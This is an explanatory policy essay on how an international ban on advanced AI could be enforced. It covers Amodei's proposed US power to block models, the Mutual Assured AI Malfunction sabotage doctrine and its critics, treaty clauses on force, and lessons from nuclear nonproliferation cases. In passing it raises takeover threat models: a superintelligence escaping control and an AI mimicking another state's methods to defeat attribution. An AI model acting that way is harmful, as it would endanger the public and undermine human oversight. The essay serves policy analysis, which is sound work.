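A government can enforce a ban on its own companies faster than any treaty body can, if its law allows it to. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed such a law for the United States. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and control of the overall pace.

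The part most relevant to a ban is a power to block AI models. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government would be able to stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. In an earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked only for the power to block or deter deployment. The wider power would cover models that a company never sells, which certification largely misses.

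Amodei argues that the rules have to bind everyone, since a single company that doesn't follow them is enough to endanger the public. Anthropic's own conduct shows how competition limits voluntary restraint. The company adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while the law Amodei wants would require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter post *AI*). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

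Amodei is not proposing a ban. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, and wants strict export controls so that China cannot catch up while American companies slow down. A Chinese government could reasonably see that as a plan to keep America ahead. But the same blocking power could enforce an international limit if both countries adopted it and let outsiders check how they used it.

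The law may not pass soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever Congress passed, and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override the veto was unlikely. Even if the law passed, officials would decide when to use it, and the Megaspeed case suggests they may hesitate when an important American company objects.

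### A company and a great power

Suppose a company with revenue of $100 billion a year expects a banned model to bring it $50 billion in profit, and inspectors would detect the training run in time with probability 0.9. If its government rarely enforces the law, with probability q = 0.2, the penalty has to be about $228 billion to deter the company, which would bankrupt it. If the government almost always enforces the law, with q = 0.9, a penalty of $11.7 billion that also ends the project is enough.

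The largest fine under the EU's AI Act, 7 percent of worldwide turnover, would come to $7 billion for this company, which is too little to deter it on its own. If regulators had a power like the one Amodei proposes and could halt the run as soon as inspectors found it, the penalty needed would fall to $6.2 billion, and the fine would be enough even without the threat of prison for the directors.

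Suppose a great power with a $20 trillion economy runs a secret project on 10,000 chips, and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding it. Suppose also that full sanctions would cost the country 10 percent of a year's output, or $2 trillion, spread over several years. That is a generous assumption, given how little sanctions shrank Russia's economy in their first year. The table shows the largest gain from the project that would still leave the country better off complying.

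| Arrangement | q | What happens to the project | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members decide case by case | 0.1 | It survives the sanctions | $100 billion |
| Sanctions start automatically | 0.6 | It survives the sanctions | $600 billion |
| Sanctions start automatically, and members can shut off the chips | 0.6 | It ends when inspectors find it | $1.2 trillion |

A government that expects AI to transform its economy could easily value a banned system at more than $1.2 trillion. Doubling the sanctions would only raise that threshold to $2.4 trillion, and members would probably refuse to bear the cost. Increasing the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.8, for example by moving more chips into joint custody, would raise the threshold to $4.8 trillion.

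## Sabotage and military force as the threat behind a ban

Economic penalties would probably not deter a great power that valued a banned AI system at several trillion dollars. Some strategists think it could be deterred by the threat that rival states would disable the project themselves, with or without a treaty or agency.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence threatens every other country, because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger them all. Its rivals would therefore have little reason to wait and see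 which happens.

A country's promise to use AI peacefully would not reassure its rivals. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, gives the example of Russia, which would take no comfort in such a promise from the United States.

### From espionage to attack

Rivals would begin by spying on each other's AI projects, as they presumably do already. If they found a dangerous one, they could secretly interfere with its training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on it, then strike its data centres. The last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side a chance to stop. Most of these steps are deterrence by denial, but the last is deterrence by punishment.

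Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects easy targets. The data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Several measures are meant to keep the arrangement stable. States would tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage and what would follow if the work continued. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing to seek dominance. Later they could add inspections.

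### Description or recommendation?

*Superintelligence Strategy* says it does not advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities. It presents MAIM as a situation that may soon exist between major powers, and suggests ways to make it stable. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article in TIME, sets out the same idea. It predicts that MAIM will become the default, but also tells the United States to make its position on rival projects clear.

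Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that they cannot tell whether the paper is describing how states will behave or recommending how they should. A commenter below their article, apparently from the paper's side, concedes that this could have been clearer. According to the commenter, the paper does both. It describes states as already having the means and the motive to cripple each other's projects, and it recommends that they keep those projects vulnerable as technology changes.

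The description could be accurate even if the arrangement is not stable, but so far there is little public evidence that it is accurate. In its critique *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage against AI progress, beyond export controls. Mazarr finds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither American nor Chinese officials seem to expect a sudden strategic defeat.

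The idea has at least reached the policy debate. In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended that American policymakers use a simulated crisis to rehearse when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project.

### Can rivals see what they are supposed to stop?

To sabotage a dangerous AI project in time, a state must first recognise it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can do this reliably. Spies can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of using data may matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come too suddenly for spies to report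 it in time, or happen in too many laboratories for them to watch.

Arnold adds that the spying could itself cause a crisis. A spy who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods, so the rival may not tolerate being watched. The rival may also spread false information to make its progress look slower.

Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. Suppose the chance that a rival has a forbidden project in any given year is 5 percent. Spies would notice a real project 80 percent of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years when there was none. After an alarm, the chance that the project exists is

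0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 percent.

A government that attacked after every alarm would hit an innocent project seven times out of ten. This figure is invented, but when forbidden projects are rare, most alarms will be false even if the intelligence is good.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but a state that has publicly promised to attack dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on a doubtful report than one that has not.

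Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals into accepting inspections. MIRI had already called this circular, because the threat requires a limit that rivals can monitor, and monitoring it requires inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and add inspections later, which might work for giant data centres that satellites can see. Arnold's objection still holds for small hidden sites and new algorithms.

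### Where the line is

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. It must be impossible to do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and explain it. The state needs the ability and the will to respond. The response must outweigh the gain from crossing the line, and the other side must care about what it stands to gain or lose.

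The hardest part of MAIM is setting the red line. Hendrycks's example is a "recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. Developers can also approach it gradually, automating a little more each month, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. It is unclear whether a rival should tolerate the rough doubling of speed that METR estimated at Anthropic but not a fivefold increase, or how it would measure either from abroad.

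A red line based on models' abilities is not much easier to use, since even developers cannot reliably predict those abilities before training. MIRI adds that a model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, and that further work after training can add abilities. A foreign government would have to judge all of this from outside.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their limits through continuing talks,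 and if the talks failed, an early, mild act of sabotage would show that the other side had gone too far.

This answer is only partly convincing. Everyone would recognise a national blackout or an invasion of Taiwan, which is MIRI's example of a case where the United States keeps its response ambiguous. In both cases, the doubt is mostly about the response. But with gradual automation, the two sides could disagree about whether anything forbidden had happened. The objection therefore still applies to a red line at recursion, though not to every possible red line.

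### Sabotage may only cause delay

Even a state that has found a forbidden project may not be able to stop it. MIRI notes that developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI hardware varies more and has many owners, so a single attack would probably miss much of it. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other, which slowed both but stopped neither. There have been few such exercises, but they are almost the only evidence available.

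Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, identify a related weakness in the threat of sabotage. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so the threat gives the state little reason to stop.

A version of the deterrence inequality shows how much certainty denial needs. Let K be the money a builder loses if sabotage ends the project, and s the chance that this happens. With no other penalty, the project is not worth starting if

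G < sK/(1 − s).

For a project costing $50 billion, this gives:

| Chance that sabotage ends the project | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|
| 50% | $50 billion |
| 80% | $200 billion |
| 90% | $450 billion |
| 99% | $4.95 trillion |

If a builder expects superintelligence to bring global dominance, the threat of sabotage will deter it only if the sabotage is almost certain to work. A builder that can start again after each attack is even harder to deter. MIRI acknowledges that cautious leaders might hold back even if sabotage were less likely to work, because governments dislike losing huge investments. But if sabotage alone is not enough to deter a builder, the threat has to include wider hostilities, which are more likely to lead to war.

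Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Threats against especially risky methods could steer a rival towards safer ones. The rival would also have to spend money on protection, leaving less for research. If it kept going despite several warnings, its intentions would be clear. They doubt that any state would continue at all costs against such a response.

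Delay is valuable, especially if it allows time to negotiate or inspect. But defending the threat on these grounds means accepting most of the objection, since a threat that only slows a determined builder cannot enforce a ban by itself.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side could identify its attacker and retaliate devastatingly. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI makes both harder. An advanced system could imitate another country's methods, so the victim might not know whom to punish, and nobody knows whether its means of retaliating would survive the attack.

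Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not depend on retaliation, because it aims to disrupt a project before it succeeds. A builder that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it will never learn who did it.

Attribution still matters for keeping the peace. A country that cannot identify its attacker may blame the wrong country. An anonymous attack is also a poor warning, because the victim may mistake it for an accident or ordinary espionage, and will not know what it has to stop doing.

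A more serious objection is that a country might not dare to attack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than that response, and a missile strike would be even more dangerous. They suggest that the United States could reject MAIM by protecting its projects and threatening massive retaliation. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

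Hendrycks and Khoja expect that as governments come to understand the danger, they will see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence. That could make leaders more willing to attack, but the target would still have its nuclear weapons, so this objection also holds, at least for anything beyond covert sabotage. The threat is much easier to believe against a smaller country without nuclear weapons or a protector.

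### What an international body would add

An international body could replace MAIM's vague red line with one that a builder can recognise, such as starting an unapproved training run above 10^24 FLOP or expelling inspectors. Both are definite acts that come well before superintelligence. MIRI recommends drawing the line earlier, for example at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, although this would delay some of AI's benefits.

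The line should also depend on something inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Experts built a device that could tell them apart by the neutrons they emitted. Inspectors have no similar test for whether an AI model will prove harmful, but they can count chips.

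Shared evidence would prevent some mistaken attacks. In the earlier example, spies raised false alarms in 10 percent of the years when there was no banned project. If inspectors checked each alarm and cut that rate to 1 percent without missing more real projects, the chance that an alarm was correct would rise from 30 to 81 percent. Other governments would also be more likely to believe neutral inspectors than the attacker's intelligence agency.

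Inspections also provide assurance, which MAIM alone does not. A government that stops its project under threat has to hope that its rivals notice and believe it. Inspectors could certify that the work had ended or, ideally, that it had never begun.

Some advocates of a ban would have the treaty authorize force. Article XII of the earlier draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* allows members to take "Protective Actions", from computer sabotage to military strikes, against anyone developing superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and under what conditions it will stop. It cannot use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government, and it must stop once the treaty body certifies that the work has ended. Other members promise not to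 retaliate.

Scher and colleagues explain that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unspoken. They prefer to state it because doing so clarifies the incentives and allows the treaty to set limits on force. They think force has to remain available as a last resort against leaders who wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them.

The article has weaknesses as a deterrent. It allows action against a state that "imminently intends" to start forbidden work, and a government with no such intention cannot easily prove it. The treaty's council reviews an attack only afterwards, when a mistake may already have started a war. Under the later version's voting rules, the United States or China could also block a finding against itself. Requiring a neutral panel to confirm the evidence before any physical attack would fix some of these problems. A panel that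 took a week would be too slow for some breakouts, but governments are also most likely to make a mistake in those cases.

### Many hands on the switch

A proposed extension of MAIM would let both an international organisation and its member states halt dangerous projects. The organisation would concentrate most of the world's advanced computing in a few secure facilities and supervise AI development there. It could cut a violator's access to the best models first, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could also switch off a facility remotely. As a last resort, any state with the means could attack a facility, so the facilities would be in remote areas.

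With 20 members, any six could use the switch. A violator would be safe only if at least 15 members, including itself, refused to act, whereas in the Security Council one friendly veto is enough to protect it. This arrangement would raise q, the chance that detection leads to a penalty. The members could also act if someone captured the organisation itself.

A low threshold also makes wrongful shutdowns more likely. If each of the 20 members independently favours a mistaken shutdown in 10 percent of disputes, six or more will favour one in about 1 percent of disputes. If each member's rate is 20 percent, that share rises to about 20 percent. Allies tend to vote together, so the real risk could be considerably higher.

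The larger difficulty is getting the great powers to hand over their chips. The proposal would pressure reluctant states partly by announcing in advance what would lead to intervention. This is compellence, the use of threats to make states give up something they already have, and it has a poor record. The switch would not work on chips that a state kept, so stopping that state would require the kind of attack that MAIM already relies on.

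### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The United States, China and Russia can each veto authorisation of force against themselves, so a state attacking one of them would have to claim self-defence.

Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers extend that right to an attack that is about to happen, using a test from a nineteenth-century dispute over the steamer *Caroline*. The danger must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The law firm ARROWS explains in *Predictive defense systems and pre-emptive strikes under international law* that striking earlier, against a threat that may develop in future, has no valid basis in the Charter and that many consider it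 aggression. Bombing a banned training run would probably be illegal under current law, because the run could be months away from producing a usable system and its owner might never attack anybody.

*Article XII* tries to solve this by stating that superintelligence threatens every country and that self-defence may require acting first. Members could hold one another to their promise not to retaliate. But the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, and states outside the agreement have not made that promise.

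According to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, most sabotage by computer would probably not count as a use of force, so the attacker would not need to claim self-defence. Other limits on interfering with foreign states would still apply. A ban could make some of this sabotage easier to justify, because a state injured by another's breach of international law may respond with otherwise unlawful measures short of force. Without a treaty, training a powerful model usually breaches no international law, so this justification would not be available.

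A physical attack would also have to comply with the rules on targets in war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and some banks there reported outages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). A fire at a French data centre in 2021 took down more than 3.6 million web pages. Building data centres far from cities protects people nearby, but an attack could still disrupt the hospitals and banks that use them. Staff would also be at risk, and UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* raises the question of whether civilians who run a data centre with both civilian and military users could lose their legal protection from attack.

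### Threats that speed up or hide a project

A government that expects an attack has good reason to finish training before it happens. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s but less than three days on a million. If rivals need two weeks to decide on an attack, a builder that can get a million chips is safer using them all, because it can finish before rivals decide. A builder with fewer chips would do better to hide them. Mazarr warns that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could then prevent it.

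Fear can drive the attacker in the same way. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour deterrence over racing, also warn that if projects become resistant to secret sabotage and cyberattacks, only missiles would remain as a threat, a situation they call dangerously unstable.

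Public warnings about superintelligence could add to the pressure. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt states into a war over AGI. Drawing on this research, the newsletter Import AI argues that telling leaders how powerful AI could become may make them more inclined to attack, but that leaders who do not know cannot prepare. Advocates of a ban face the same problem because they have to convince governments that the danger is extreme.

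Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing in AI and make their societies more resilient. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so no single moment would justify a war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry harder to destroy.

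These strategies would reduce the temptation to strike first, but one part of Mazarr's plan, hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, would make a ban harder to enforce because it would hinder inspectors as well as attackers. A treaty could instead forbid attacks on any site that inspectors can enter freely and have found to comply. India and Pakistan made a simpler agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992. A similar agreement for AI would give governments a reason to declare their data centres, because only declared sites would be protected.

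## What happened when states broke nuclear rules

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Dozens of others could build a bomb if they chose to, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

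New attempts have also become rarer. Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of a political scientist who studies the subject.

Kennedy's numbers may have been too high, so the difference between them and the actual number of nuclear states does not measure what the NPT achieved. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the arms control expert Robert Einhorn points to the norm against proliferation, export controls, IAEA monitoring and the threat of sanctions as reasons nuclear weapons did not spread further. American military alliances probably helped too. An AI body could copy some of these much more easily than others, so it matters which ones were effective.

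### Four programmes that ended

Four countries that gave up nuclear weapons programmes had different reasons for stopping.

| Country | How far it got | What pushed it to stop | What IAEA inspectors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium | American threats to the alliance and to loans, 1975–76 | Little |
| Taiwan | Ran a suitable reactor and worked on extracting plutonium | American pressure in 1976–77, and again in 1988 after a scientist defected | Noticed irregularities in the 1970s |
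| South Africa | Built six bombs | Fewer threats on its borders, isolation and the approaching end of white rule, 1989–91 | Checked the dismantling afterwards |
| Libya | Imported centrifuge parts and a bomb design | Sanctions, secret talks with Washington and London, and the seizure of a shipment in 2003 | Missed the programme, then helped to oversee its removal |

Inspectors alone did not end the programme in any of the four cases. Taiwan's stopped for good because of an insider, Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of its nuclear research institute, who had been reporting to the CIA for years. He left for the United States in January 1988, and Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor.

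Inspectors were more useful once a government had decided to stop. After South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, inspectors spent about two years comparing its records with the uranium it handed over. Without that work, its neighbours would have had to take its word that no bombs remained. CSIS notes that the IAEA did similar work in Iraq in the 1990s and in Libya after 2003.

Alliances affect both sides of the deterrence inequality. A country that trusts a powerful ally to defend it gains less from having its own bomb, which lowers G. It could also lose the alliance by building one, which raises S. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017), a dissertation based on declassified American records, calls security guarantees remarkably useful in preventing proliferation, but examines three exceptions: Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all took some steps towards a bomb while under American protection.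 South Korea's effort began around the time the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971, so the guarantee may have worked only as long as the ally believed it.

### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Sanctions seem to work rarely if one counts only the times governments imposed them. Miller found in *Stopping the Bomb* that they succeeded in 3 of 22 cases where a weapons programme was already under way, according to *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a collection of reviews of the book.

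Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that most of the effect of sanctions is invisible because the threat of them deters the leaders with the most to lose from ever starting a nuclear programme. Leaders who start one anyway have already decided that the bomb is worth the sanctions, so imposing them rarely changes their minds.

Suppose 30 governments are tempted to build a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 20 of them. The other 10 go ahead and are sanctioned, and one of them stops. An observer who counts only imposed sanctions sees a success rate of 10 percent, although the policy prevented 21 of the 30 bombs. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, makes the same point about traffic laws, saying we can judge them only if we also count the drivers who don't speed.

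Miller tested whether the threat of US sanctions deters states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, studying countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s by writing sanctions into law. Miller found that since then, countries that depend heavily on the United States for trade or protection have been deterred from starting programmes, and only insulated, inward-looking regimes have pursued the bomb. The pattern was similar whether or not the statistical model included NPT membership.

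Sanctions can still stop an existing programme if its government misjudged them. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the American sanctions laws existed. Iraq and Iran may have expected American sanctions but not the much broader international ones that followed. In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, a doctoral thesis, Miller found that the target also has to depend on the United States for sanctions to work.

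One reviewer, Julia Macdonald, points out that the main exporters of nuclear technology tightened their rules in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from sanctions. Another, Andrew Coe, disputes Miller's view that rewards work less well than sanctions. He thinks American offers failed to move France and Pakistan because both expected to get the benefits whatever they did. An AI body that offered chips or safe models to its members would have the same problem if non-members could get them too.

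Pakistan's case also shows that q can collapse for reasons unrelated to the breach. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and stopped pressing it about its nuclear programme. Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998.

A large civilian industry can make cheating riskier. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. Their power programmes attract monitoring and leave them more vulnerable to sanctions, which raises both p and S.

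### What the treaty itself added

The effect of the NPT is hard to measure because governments choose whether to join, and those with no interest in a bomb have the least reason to stay out.

A treaty that has no effect can still appear to work if countries that don't want a bomb are more likely to sign it. Suppose 80 of 100 countries have no interest in a bomb and all of them sign. Of the 20 that are interested, 10 sign and 10 don't, and half of each group starts a weapons programme, so signing makes no difference. Only 5 of the 90 members (about 6 percent) then have a programme, compared with 5 of the 10 non-members (50 percent).

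Some evidence suggests that countries select themselves in this way. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied 109 states that could join regional treaties banning nuclear weapons. States that were involved in military conflicts or had nuclear resources, and so had more reason or ability to build a bomb, were less likely to ratify.

The most careful attempt to correct for this is *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, a 2016 article by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to join the NPT in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were about as likely to join and similar in other ways. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

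Matching can account only for differences researchers can measure, and a government that wants a bomb tries to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. But few countries have sought the bomb, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's findings. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, 6 linked the treaty to less proliferation and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

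The treaty probably did reduce proliferation, though perhaps by less than a factor of six. One plausible way it did so was by binding later governments. CSIS describes a country that joins under leaders who don't want the bomb and later gets leaders who do. The new leaders would have to cheat under inspection or expel the inspectors, which would reveal their plans.

The regime seems to discourage countries from starting a programme but make those that already have one less likely to give it up, according to a study described by the Rising Powers Initiative. This fits Miller's results, since a government that starts a programme despite the risks is unusually determined.

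### Iraq: nobody noticed

Iraq belonged to the NPT throughout the 1980s, and inspectors visited its declared reactors regularly. They found nothing wrong, while thousands of people worked on a bomb in buildings the inspectors did not routinely enter.

After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators discovered that Iraq had a bomb design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kg enough for a weapon. Much of the uranium was research reactor fuel that the agency was already counting. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had begun a crash effort to turn this fuel into a bomb. CSIS reports that experts later thought Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test.

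Deterrence failed here because p was too low. Other countries could not threaten to punish a programme they did not know about, and they discovered Iraq's only because it had started a war for other reasons. The IAEA then gained the wider powers described earlier, but it still largely missed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Israel found that reactor through its own intelligence and bombed it in 2007.

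### Did the attack on Osirak help?

In June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that France had supplied and that had not yet started running. Defenders of the attack argue that it kept Saddam Hussein from getting plutonium and so delayed an Iraqi bomb by years.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a more mixed conclusion in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which drew on new Iraqi sources. Before the attack, Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had not firmly decided to build one. The reactor was poorly suited to the purpose, partly because French engineers and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it. The attack prompted Saddam to begin a secret weapons programme. It also forced Iraq to enrich uranium, which was slower and more difficult than making plutonium.

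Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who worked on the programme and later fled, said that it grew from about 400 people to 7,000 after the attack. Other Iraqi scientists have questioned Hamza's reliability, so these numbers may be exaggerated, but there is little doubt that the programme grew.

The attack therefore seems to have slowed the technical work but hastened the decision to build a bomb. It also moved the work from a reactor that foreigners could watch to sites they did not know about, which lowered p. Saddam might have ordered a secret programme anyway during Iraq's long war with Iran, and a finished reactor would have given Iraq another route to a bomb. Even so, the attack did not stop Iraq from coming close to a bomb ten years later.

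Syria is not known to have rebuilt its programme after the 2007 attack, but the civil war that began in 2011 may be part of the reason. Two cases are too few to show when bombing a nuclear site works.

### North Korea: detected and not stopped

Inspections in North Korea worked as intended. In 1992, soon after the country let them begin, inspectors' samples showed that it had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT.

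The other countries had few good ways to respond. The United States considered bombing the reactor, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. China, the North's main trading partner, did not want the regime to collapse. North Korea traded too little with the United States for American sanctions to hurt it much.

In 1994, the United States negotiated an agreement under which North Korea stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The agreement collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

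In North Korea's case, both the chance of a penalty (q) and its severity (S) were too low. The IAEA's Board referred the country to the UN Security Council in 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. If detection is certain but the chance of a penalty is only 0.2, and the project survives the penalty, the penalty must be at least 5 times the gain to deter a state. North Korea's leaders appear to value the bomb as a guarantee of their own survival, so it's doubtful that any sanctions could have been that severe.

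The sanctions on North Korea became very broad after 2006, but they had to make the country give up weapons it already had. It has tested five more bombs since that year. CSIS describes North Korea as the only NPT member that the treaty ultimately failed to deter from producing and testing nuclear weapons.

### Iran: a bargain, then bombs

Iran's case has involved nearly every tool a treaty body might use. Exiles revealed a secret enrichment plant in 2002, and the IAEA described much of the rest of the programme in reports from 2003 onwards. The UN imposed sanctions from 2006, and the United States and Europe later restricted Iran's oil sales and banks. In 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits on enrichment and unusually thorough inspections in return for sanctions relief.

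Detection and punishment had worked against Iran, but the assurance that sanctions would stay lifted if it complied then failed. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in May 2018 and brought back its sanctions, even though the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. A year later Iran started breaking them, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent used in weapons.

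In the version of the inequality that allows for wrongful punishment, no penalty deters once f, the chance that a complying state is punished anyway, reaches pq. After 2018, Iran's leaders could reasonably think they had reached that point. Miller (2019) recommended making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, and not withholding it because of other disputes. Miller thought this might sometimes mean lifting sanctions unrelated to nuclear weapons.

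Libya's experience may have made it harder for other states to believe that they will be safe if they disarm. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the bargain with Libya had been a trick to disarm the country before attacking it.

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack, and in 12 days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

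Three months later, UN sanctions returned through the automatic mechanism in the 2015 agreement, which Britain, France and Germany had triggered. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, so the mechanism raised q less than its designers had hoped.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, beginning a wider war and killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that in June the American and Iranian governments signed a 14-point memorandum of broad principles for ending the war. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites. Iran answered that they could come only after a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026).

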